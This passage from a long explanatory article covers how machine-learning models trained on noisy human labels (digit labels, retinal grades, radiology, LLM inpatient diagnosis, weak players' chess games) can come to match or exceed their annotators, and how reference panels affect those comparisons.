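Han's method, co-teaching, trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples whose labels it fits best, since those labels are more likely to be correct, and the other network trains on them. The two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. With half the MNIST labels wrong, co-teaching raised the final accuracy from 66% to 91%.

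Correcting the loss has a better theoretical basis than selecting examples. If developers know how often annotators mistake each category for another, they can convert the network's predictions about the right answers into predictions about the noisy labels, and compare those with the actual labels. With unlimited data, this leads to the best possible classifier. In practice it often does worse than selecting examples, and researchers usually blamed how hard it is to estimate the annotators' error rates.

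Feng, Zhi and colleagues tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) by supplying the exact noise rates. Accuracy still peaked early and then fell to the level of a network trained without correction. The theory concerns averages over unlimited data, but a large network can fit every label in a finite training set individually, so the averaging no longer applies. Memorisation therefore still needs to be prevented even when the noise rates are known.

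### Retraining on the model's own predictions

If a trained model is more accurate than its labels, developers can replace the labels with its predictions and train again. Das and colleagues proved that this can improve accuracy further for a linear classifier with two categories, when labels are flipped at random at a rate close to one half. The improvement is larger when the categories are far apart, because the first model then corrects many wrong labels on examples far from the boundary. In one simulation, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7%. Retraining made no difference when they moved the categories closer together.

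They also tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as deer, horses and trucks. They added random errors to the labels, as an organisation might to protect people's privacy, and kept 5,000 correctly labelled images to decide when to stop training. In the noisiest version, only 32.6% of the labels were right. The first model's predictions for the same images were right 59.3% of the time, and those that matched the given label were right 76.2% of the time.

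| Training | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| First model, trained on the given labels | 57.8% |
| Retrained on all its predictions | 60.1% |
| Retrained only where prediction and label matched | 63.8% |

The last method worked best even though it used only about 31% of the images. A random wrong label seldom matches the model's prediction, so a match is good evidence that both are right. But if the model has learned a mistake that annotators often make, its predictions will match their wrong labels too, and retraining will reinforce the mistake.

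### Errors that depend on the example

Annotators' mistakes usually follow patterns. Suppose 5% of the images in a collection are sevens written in a style that people mistake for a one 70% of the time, and every other label is right. Then 3.5% of the labels are wrong. The most common label for these sevens is 1, so a model that learns the most common label gets all of them wrong. Its error rate is 5%, which makes it less accurate than its labels. More data of the same kind would only make it learn the mistake more reliably.

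In the two-category formula, the noise rate η becomes η(x), which depends on the example. Even when the overall noise rate is low, η(x) can exceed one half for some kinds of example. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee the right answers where errors have changed the most common label. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two categories, showing that in the worst case some error proportional to the noise level always remains.

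In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters with real human errors. They paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, three workers per image, and compared the answers with the official labels. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and majority votes 9%. For a harder test, Wei and colleagues built a "worst" set by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had made a mistake, which made 40% of the labels wrong.

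Researchers trained the same ordinary network on the workers' labels and on artificial labels with the same confusion rates. The chance that a deer was labeled a horse varied from picture to picture in the workers' labels but was the same for every deer in the artificial ones.

| Training labels | Labels that are right | Network trained on workers' labels | Network trained on artificial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
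| One worker per image | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Majority vote of three workers | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| "Worst" set | 59.8% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The network was more accurate than its labels in all three cases with artificial labels. When it was trained on the workers' labels, it was only about two percentage points more accurate than single workers and was less accurate than their majority vote. It reached 92.9% accuracy when trained on the official labels. Wei and colleagues also found that the network memorised the workers' errors more easily than artificial ones.

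Better methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. DivideMix, which identifies suspicious labels and trains on those images without relying on their labels, reached 95% on both the single-worker and the majority labels. Zhu and colleagues did better with a simpler approach. They trained only a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a network that had already learned to represent images without using labels. The classifier, which has little capacity to memorise individual images, reached 98.8% with one worker's labels and 95.7% with the "worst" set. Much of this accuracy comes from what DINOv2 had learned beforehand, so the results don't measure what averaging the labels can achieve by itself.

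Such high accuracy is possible because the right digit usually remained the most probable label despite the workers' errors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even in the "worst" set, the errors changed the most probable label for at most about 4% of images.

Lim, Larson and Leach (*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, 2024) looked for labelling errors that networks learn as if they were correct. They trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10 with workers' labels, leaving out different images each time. For some mislabelled images, networks that had not trained on the image still predicted its wrong label more than 60% of the time. These networks could not have memorised the label, so they must have learned the mistake from similar images. The images formed clusters, including a group of deer that workers often labelled as horses. Lim and colleagues note that these animals look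 like moose, in which case both labels are wrong.

They then created artificial errors in tight clusters of similar images. All the methods they tested did worse with these than with the same number of errors near the boundaries between categories, by 4.5 to 9 percentage points when 35% of the labels were wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* that networks tolerate label errors better when their structure suits the true pattern more than the pattern of the errors.

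In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created more realistic label errors by degrading images and having a group of models label them. On MNIST, random specks can close the gaps in a 5 so that it looks like an 8, and thicker strokes can turn a 4 into something like a 9. They then attached the resulting labels to the original, clear images and trained new networks on them. In their CIFAR-10 tests, with 10% to 20% of labels wrong, the training methods co-teaching and DivideMix performed about as well as on an earlier kind of artificial noise. But in other settings these methods failed, even though they had coped with a similar amount of the earlier noise. A developer therefore can't predict from the noise rate alone whether a method will work.

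The labels in this test still came from models, not people. Chew and colleagues criticise the field for designing algorithms to detect or correct wrong labels while largely ignoring how people come to make the mistakes.

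## Eye doctors grading photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody treats it in time. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina, which they grade on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (meaning abnormal new vessels are growing). Clinics commonly refer patients graded moderate or worse. The grade can depend on a single microaneurysm, a bulge in a vessel wall that looks like a tiny red dot.

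Guan and colleagues opened their paper with the noisy digits, but its main subject is these photographs. Different doctors gave a photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, whereas a doctor who regraded a photograph later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. Momentary lapses and borderline photographs could explain why doctors contradicted themselves. Doctors disagreed with each other about 15 percentage points more often than with themselves, which suggests lasting differences between them, such as some being stricter than others. A method that tracks who gave each grade can try to correct for these differences.

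### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless doctor as much influence as a careful one. Weighting the votes by accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy seems to require the right answers, which are what the vote was meant to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for errors in patient records. Their method estimates the answers and the annotators' accuracy in turn:

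1. Guess the true label of every example, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each annotator. For retinal grades, one entry would be how often the doctor answers "mild" when the true grade is moderate.
3. Use the tables to calculate how probable each possible label is for every example. Annotators who seem more accurate now count for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities as the new guesses, and repeat until the results stop changing.

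Suppose doctors A, B and C each decide whether 100 photographs show disease. All three agree on 47 photographs. A disagrees with the other two on 11, and B and C each do so on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that half the photographs show disease and that each doctor is equally accurate on diseased and healthy eyes, so that a single number can replace each doctor's error table.

A matches the majority on 89 photographs, and B and C match it on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 89%, 79% and 79%. On the other 11 photographs, A disagrees with both colleagues. Either A is right and both colleagues are wrong, which has probability 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039, or A is wrong and both colleagues are right, which has probability 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. The chance that A is right is 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%. The majority vote had treated it as zero. In the next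 round, each of these photographs counts as 0.36 of a correct answer for A and 0.64 of one for B and for C, which changes the estimates of their accuracy.

| Round | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The method eventually chooses A's label even when B and C both disagree with it. This is possible because B and C each agree with A more often (on 68 photographs) than with each other (58), as we would expect if A were the most accurate. If the final estimates are right, the new labels are 95% accurate, compared with 89% for the majority vote. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", and it takes many rounds to reach these estimates.

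The calculation assumes that the doctors make their mistakes independently. Suppose B and C trained together and make exactly the same mistakes, but are still right 70% of the time. They agree on every photograph, and A agrees with them on 68. The method estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A only 68%, and its labels include all of B and C's shared mistakes.

Even with independent errors, Dawid–Skene improves on majority voting only if annotators differ in quality. In a university lecture, *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise*, Zhao (2026) simulated four annotators, one of whom answered at random. Majority voting got 71.2% of the labels right and Dawid–Skene got 78.8%. When a reasonably good annotator replaced the random one, Dawid–Skene's advantage fell to 1.2 percentage points.

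### A network that imitates 31 doctors

Guan and colleagues trained a baseline network on 126,522 photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. Only a few of these doctors had graded each photograph, and the network learned to predict their average opinion. It was tested on 3,547 other photographs, for which three retina specialists had discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a grade. The network gave the wrong grade 23.83% of the time.

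They then gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and one more for all the other doctors combined. The outputs share the layers that analyse the photograph, but each learns only from the grades of its own doctor or group. For a new photograph, the network averages the 31 predictions.

In Goldberg's study, every psychologist rated every patient, so averaging the 29 linear models would have given the same result as modelling the average rating. But each eye doctor graded a different selection of photographs, so a photograph's average grade depends partly on whether strict or lenient doctors graded it. With a separate output for each doctor, the network can learn how strict each doctor is instead of fitting those differences to features of the photographs.

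In a second stage of training, the network learns how much weight to give each modelled doctor. For each training photograph, it combines the predictions for the doctors who did not grade it and compares the result with the average grade from those who did. It then adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. A modelled doctor receives more weight if it predicts colleagues' opinions well, and more still if its errors differ from those of the other modelled doctors.

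| Method | Errors on the five-point scale | Errors on "moderate or worse" |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| Re-estimate the labels first, with a method similar to Dawid–Skene | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| Model 31 doctors and average them equally | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| Model 31 doctors and learn their weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |
| Let the weights vary with the photograph | 20.63% | 9.12% |

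The best version made about 14% fewer errors than the baseline, mostly because it modelled the doctors separately. But since colleagues' opinions are the only target, a doctor who correctly sees something the others all miss gets no credit for it.

Guan and colleagues don't report how accurate the doctors were on the test photographs. The square-root bound that Xu and colleagues proved implies that doctors who agree 55.4% of the time can be right at most 74% of the time on average, and the network was right 79.4% of the time. However, the two figures may come from photographs of different difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that the network was more accurate than the doctors it learned from.

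### Learning the annotators' reliability and the model together

Dawid–Skene uses only the labels. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) added a model that also uses the examples. In each round, the model learns from the current estimates of the true labels, and its predictions help revise those estimates. If a scan looks like others that were probably cancer, the method rates a radiologist who calls it cancer as more reliable.

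The method gives each annotator a weight equal to the sum of two log-odds, one for the annotator's accuracy on diseased cases and one for healthy cases. An annotator who is right 90% of the time on both has a weight of 2 × ln(0.9/0.1), or 4.4, while one who is right 60% of the time on both has a weight of 0.8. One annotator with 90% accuracy therefore narrowly outvotes five with 60% accuracy.

Raykar and colleagues tested this on MRI scans of 75 breast lesions. Four radiologists had judged the scans, and biopsies had established which lesions were cancerous. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Training on the radiologists' majority vote gave an AUC of 0.828, and learning the radiologists' reliability at the same time raised it to 0.879. Training on the biopsy results gave 0.909, so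 on this small set the method closed more than half of the gap between majority-vote and biopsy labels.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply the same idea to language models. They assume that an annotator with reliability r, choosing among K possible labels, gives label y with probability

r × (the model's probability for y) + (1−r)/K

The second term represents random guessing. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's r together. If an annotator's labels rarely fit what the model has learned from everyone else, r falls and those labels have less influence. This works even when each example has only one label and voting is impossible.

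They tested it on three collections of text labelled by crowd workers, keeping only the most and least reliable workers in each. It was more accurate than the best competing method in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. It also helped in simulations where annotators' wrong answers followed a pattern instead of being random guesses. But the errors still fell on examples at random, so the simulations didn't include examples that mislead everybody.

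### Majority vote and adjudication

Every method so far needs trustworthy labels for testing, and a majority vote may not provide them. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade 1,813 photographs separately and then discuss each disagreement until they agreed. Individually, the specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease in the final consensus. Their majority vote had found 88%, and the other 12% were identified only through discussion.

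Krause and colleagues also collected grades from three general ophthalmologists, whose majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. In 69 of these, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm. Another 39 involved artefacts, such as dust on the camera lens that looks like disease. Most of the doctors can easily misjudge the same speck, and a vote can't correct that error, but a discussion can because one doctor can point out the speck to the others. The specialists also found that the official definitions left some boundaries between grades unclear, so they agreed on more precise definitions.

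The same network's measured accuracy depended on the reference standard. For moderate or worse disease, an early version had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against their adjudicated consensus. An improved version had an AUC of 0.986 against both, so the gain looked about a third larger with adjudicated labels.

For mild or worse disease, the difference was larger. Sharper images raised the network's AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was measured against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 when it was measured against the majority vote. A microaneurysm may fill less than one pixel of a low-resolution image, so sharper images probably helped the network find the ones that doctors often miss. Some of those correct detections would count as errors when measured against the majority vote.

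Krause and colleagues concluded that the final network was about as accurate as an individual specialist. It found 97.1% of moderate or worse cases, while the ophthalmologists found about 75%, but it also raised more false alarms (7.7% of the other photographs, compared with 0.9% to 2.5% for the ophthalmologists). The researchers had set it to miss as few cases as possible. Its exact grade differed from the consensus on 257 photographs, compared with 193 for the three ophthalmologists' majority vote. This comparison therefore does not clearly show that the network was more accurate than the doctors.

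### When the panel is uncertain too

Adjudication produces a single answer even when the experts remain unsure. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, examined how this affects comparisons between doctors and models. They used 500 chest X-rays labeled by five radiologists and took the majority answer as correct. If three of the five support an answer, another radiologist with similar training should match it only about 60% of the time.

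Elangovan and colleagues found that three radiologists matched the majority label of five others 63% of the time where the five had split three to two, and 95% of the time where they had been unanimous. On the task of spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists' F1 score was 0.98 on the unanimous images, more than 0.22 ahead of the AI models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the split images, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. A single score for all the images would mix the two results and could make a weak model look as good as an expert. They therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

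The choice of reference standard can also change whether AI appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI assistant. Judged by the labels in the public dataset the images came from, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

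One possible reason is that the assistant had learned from labels in the same collection. If it repeated an error in those labels, a student who followed it would have scored a point. But the panel's labels may not be better than the originals, since its members had agreed only weakly before their discussion. Dropping 23 images also made a real benefit harder to detect.

Other recent work describes similar problems. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study in which an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) considers software that looks for false statements in medical text. If the reference standard includes only the errors that every original annotator marked, a program appears to be wrong when it finds a real error that one of them missed.

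### Ten AI systems and the ward doctors of a Johannesburg hospital

Recent comparisons of AI systems with doctors cover whole cases rather than single images. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored plans for 149 primary-care cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians averaged 66.9 for their choice of diagnostic tests, while the five AI systems averaged between 72.1 and 90.3. Business Day, a South African newspaper, mentions a 2026 study in *Science* in which AI systems were better than doctors at emergency-room diagnosis.

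The newspaper was reporting on a study at Chris Hani Baragwanath, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave patients' files, including scans and laboratory results, to ten commercial language models released by late 2025. The models had not trained on this hospital's diagnoses, so the study doesn't test whether a model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. It does show how far an expert panel can determine which diagnosis is correct.

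Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 files and agreed on a diagnosis for each before seeing the conclusions of the ward doctors or a model. Roughly at random, the researchers sampled 139 of the files, and they chose the other 161 because the ward's and the models' diagnoses differed most. Three AI models then scored every diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the specialists'. The score combined the accuracy of the diagnosis, the list of alternatives considered and the risk to the patient if doctors acted on the diagnosis.

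| | All 300 files | Roughly random files (139) | Most disputed files (20), scored against senior specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (GPT-5.1) | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.29 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 2.87 | 2.95 | 2.48 |
| Ward doctors | 2.50 | 2.63 | 2.25 |
| Original pairs of specialists | | | 2.57 |

All ten models scored higher than the ward doctors, including on the roughly random files. Part of the gap arose because ward doctors' notes often don't list alternative diagnoses. On the accuracy of the diagnosis alone, the ward scored 2.72 and the models between 2.91 and 3.36. The ward doctors also worked under time pressure and often with incomplete information, whereas the models and the specialists read the assembled file afterwards. Between 10% and 18% of the models' diagnoses still scored low enough to suggest a serious risk to the patient, compared with about 22% of the ward's.

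AI models may be unreliable scorers, and these three might also have favoured their own diagnoses, since they were among the ten contestants. Bassett and colleagues found no sign of such favouritism. The models' scores also followed the specialists' scores more closely than a second human panel's did, although that panel scored only 30 diagnoses.

These scores can't show whether any model was better than the specialists, because the specialists' own diagnoses would get full marks by definition. Bassett and colleagues therefore had the two most senior panels diagnose the 20 files on which the models and the specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models matched the senior panels' diagnoses better than the original specialists did, though the lead was statistically clear for only two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

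This suggests that some of the models' apparent errors were the specialists' errors. It doesn't show that the models were better overall, because the rechecked files were those where the ten models strongly disagreed with the panel, which is where the panel was most likely to be wrong. Nobody rechecked the other 280 files in this way. The senior doctors also saw both the panel's and the models' diagnoses before deciding, so a persuasive but wrong diagnosis could have influenced them.

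### Biopsies, further scans and later disease

Even the most senior panel can only interpret what the photograph shows, so researchers need other evidence to find errors that every reader of the photograph would make. Krause and colleagues, for example, had doctors look for swelling at the centre of the retina. An ordinary photograph shows only fatty deposits that tend to accompany the swelling, so a panel could agree completely about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling. Diagnosing it properly usually takes a three-dimensional view or a scan of the retina's layers.

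A biopsy provides such evidence for cancer, but doctors have little reason to biopsy a lesion that looks harmless. A test set of only biopsied lesions therefore leaves out most of the cancers that doctors mistook for something harmless, the cases where a model could improve on doctors most. Biopsies also need interpretation. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that examining tissue under a microscope, the accepted standard for diagnosing skin disease, produces only moderate agreement.

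Researchers can also wait to see which patients become ill, but this can take years, and treatment complicates the result. If a doctor spots early disease and treats it successfully, the patient stays well, and the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

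## A chess model trained on the games of weak players

The result of a chess game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so researchers can measure a player's strength without a panel of experts. They can train a model only to imitate weak players and then test whether it plays better than those players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran this test in *Transcendence* (2024). They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data.

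Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on games that people had played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess gives each player a rating, which is around 1500 for an average player. The networks were called ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, and each was trained on games between players rated no higher than the number in its name. The label for each position was the move that a person had played, good or bad.

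Each network has 50 million adjustable weights and, like a language model, learns to predict the next character in the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). Nobody gave the networks the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The records included the results of the games, but the networks were trained only to predict accurately, unlike programs that learn by winning and losing.

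### Sampling temperature

The network assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 turns them into 78%, 20% and 2%, and 0.1 gives the first move 99.9%. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable continuation.

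Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. Each network played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, well above the rating of any player whose games they had learned from. At higher temperatures they lost this advantage. ChessFormer 1500 didn't significantly exceed its cap at any temperature.

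Zhang and colleagues estimated Stockfish's rating by having it play other programs on Lichess, then estimated the networks' ratings from their games against Stockfish. The estimates for Stockfish have margins of error of about 45 to 60 points, which is too small to explain ChessFormer 1000's lead of nearly 500 points but large enough to matter when a network's rating is close to its cap.

### Why a perfect imitator can't beat the best player

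Suppose the training data comes from *k* players, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A network that imitates them perfectly plays each move as often as they do on average. If R is the average quality of a player's moves, the imitator's score is

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the imitator can't outperform the best player. More data or a larger network makes no difference, because the proof already assumes perfect imitation.

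Lowering the temperature makes the network copy the players' mistakes less often than they make them, because it plays the move most common among the players, which amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the network beats the best player at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable move.

Whether the vote beats the best player depends on which positions each player gets wrong. Suppose players A, B and C face three positions, each with one good move.

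| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Good | Good | Good |
| 2 | Good | Blunder | Good | Good |
| 3 | Good | Good | Blunder | Good |

Each player finds the good move in two of three positions. A model that imitates the players perfectly plays the good move two-thirds of the time in every position, so on average it does no better than they do. Choosing the players' most common move in each position gives the good move in all three.

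Now suppose that B plays correctly in position 2 but makes the same blunder as A in position 1. Every player still finds two good moves, but the majority vote is now wrong in position 1, so it does no better than they do. Voting can even do worse than the players. If A and B make the same blunder in position 1, B and C in position 2, and A and C in position 3, each player finds one good move, but the vote is wrong in all three positions. Similarly, averaging the ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists couldn't remove the errors they shared.

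As with the mostly wrong digit labels, the good move only has to be more common than any other single move. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) describe two players who both choose badly most of the time. Suppose each plays the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder that the other never makes. Their combined moves are then 40% the good move, 30% the first player's blunder and 30% the second player's. A network that always picks the most common move plays the good move every time.

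Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing the most common move also beats a single player who sometimes moves at random, and a group in which each player plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all others.

The theory assumes that every player supplies moves for every position. But almost every game is unique after about move 15, so the data contains only one person's move for most later positions. The network has to combine moves from positions it represents as similar, much as the digit networks combined different images of the same digit.

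### A few positions account for much of the gain

Zhang and colleagues had ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish at one of its weaker settings. For each of ChessFormer's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same network at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The change was small in many positions but more than 5 points in some. In one example, Black's rook is pinned in front of the queen, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss. As the temperature falls, the network settles on that move.

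The network was still far from perfect at the lowest temperature, where it chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues think it became stronger mainly by avoiding occasional serious mistakes, which often decide games between weak players. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they didn't test whether the positions with the largest gains were the ones that decided the games.

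### Why the third network didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra, scattered mistakes. Voting removes those mistakes and leaves play at about 1500. Players rated 1500 have more of their remaining weaknesses in common, so they don't resemble 2000-rated players who make extra, scattered mistakes.

To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in each dataset. For a position with *n* legal moves, they calculated

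variety = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where *p* is the share of players who chose each move. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average variety fell as the rating cap rose, as they had predicted.

This is only indirect evidence. The researchers could measure variety only in positions that appeared more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Voting helps when players make different mistakes, but the formula doesn't separate mistakes from good moves. It counts a choice between two equally good moves as variety, although voting doesn't help there.

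Later matches make another explanation less likely, that a network of this size can't play much better than 1500. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) tested a new chess network against ChessFormer 1500 and against an older network of the same size whose training games had no rating cap. The new network was 363 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500 but only 166 points stronger than the older network. This implies that the older network was about 200 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500, although differences in training other than the cap may have contributed.

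Research on Maia, an earlier family of chess networks, provides more direct evidence that weak players share mistakes. Each version learned from the games of players within a 100-point rating range. The University of Toronto's CSSLab (2020) reports that when a player made a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time. The lab points out that nobody could predict these players' blunders if they were purely random.

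Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had also noticed the effect of voting. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, they compare playing the version trained on 1100-rated players to playing a committee of such players, which averages out individual mistakes but still makes many human-like blunders. That version plays at a rating of about 1500, and Zhang and Malach say it was the main inspiration for their study.

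Here too, the advantage seems to disappear when the training games come from stronger players. One Lichess page lists the version trained on 1100-rated players at 1459 in fast games, while another lists the version trained on 1900-rated players at only 1686. The pages date from different times, and a program's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it. Anderson and colleagues, however, had reported that every version played above the level of its training games.

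### Tests outside chess

Zhang and colleagues also simulated five experts who sorted points into ten categories, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A simple model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts' errors differed enough and the temperature was low. In a test with real language models, reducing randomness by lowering the temperature improved answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but the test didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

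Badanin's project included a clearer test of which errors a low temperature removes. A large language model wrote descriptions of how people had played in three million cases, and a smaller model learned to imitate those descriptions. The large model's descriptions varied between attempts. At a temperature of zero, the small model always gave the most likely description, so it agreed with the large model's descriptions slightly better than a second attempt by the large model did.

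But the small model also copied the large model's false claims. About 4.5% of its descriptions, close to the large model's own rate, contradicted the record of the game, for instance by mentioning a sacrifice that never happened. When Badanin removed the 20% of training cases in which an automatic check had found a contradiction and retrained the small model, the rate fell to 0.5%. Badanin used the same check to filter the training cases and to measure the final rate, so errors that it couldn't detect may have remained.

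### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is not the only way for an imitator to surpass its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

- **Skill denoising** removes mistakes that differ from expert to expert.
- **Skill selection** uses the answers of whichever experts know the subject.
- **Skill generalisation** combines different experts' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

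They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. Because the world was fictional, the language models couldn't have learned about it beforehand. They trained the models on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts.

In the test of denoising, each expert knew a random share of the facts and believed something false about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model answering at temperature 0 got more than 80% right. The experts' false beliefs differed from one another, so the truth was usually the most common answer. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

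Selection requires experts to write more about the subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a perfect imitator is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time in both fields, even at a temperature of 1, while each expert averages only 70% across the two. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it covers only the case where every expert is equally likely to supply any answer.

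Abreu and colleagues express the requirement for two experts, *a* and *b*, as

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers a question, g is that expert's share of the training answers to the question, and E is the average over all questions. So the experts who are better on a question must tend to write more about it. In the simulation, experts knew as little as 1% of the facts, but a model could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

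Selection can fail when the people who write most about a subject are wrong about it. Cunningham (2023) notes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model that imitates humans will answer questions about insects like an entomologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer.

*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess program with a form of selection built in. The researchers trained separate networks on the games of individual grandmasters, combined five of them, and added a component that learned which two to rely on at each step. The combination played better than any of the separate networks. It also beat versions whose networks had learned from random mixtures of the same grandmasters' games, which suggests that specialisation helped. The program was still much weaker than the grandmasters it imitated.

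To test generalisation, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts, such as which award a film's screenwriter had won. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, but no expert knew both. The model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly and had seen 80,000 examples of two-fact questions that a single expert could answer. It got 34% of the new questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. More varied wording of the individual facts raised its accuracy to 37%. Letting the model name the screenwriter before giving the award raised it to over 60%, because each step then required only a fact that some expert had known.

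Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to combine facts. Memorising the answers to 80,000 two-fact questions takes 80,000 entries, whereas storing the 54,500 individual facts and a rule for combining them takes fewer. If training favours the simplest solution, the model should therefore learn the rule, which would also work for new questions. The model scored 34%, which suggests that it learned the rule only partly.

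Cunningham distinguishes between outperforming the best person overall and outperforming, on each question, whoever answers that question best. Removing noise and combining specialists can achieve the first, but the second requires something more, such as combining knowledge that no single person has or finding a pattern that people have missed. Abreu and colleagues' three categories don't include discovering entirely new skills.

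## Backgammon and Go programs that stopped copying experts

A program that learns only from people's moves is unlikely to find a good move that those people all overlook. Around 1990 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built the backgammon programs Neurogammon, which learned from an expert's choices, and TD-Gammon, which learned from games against itself.

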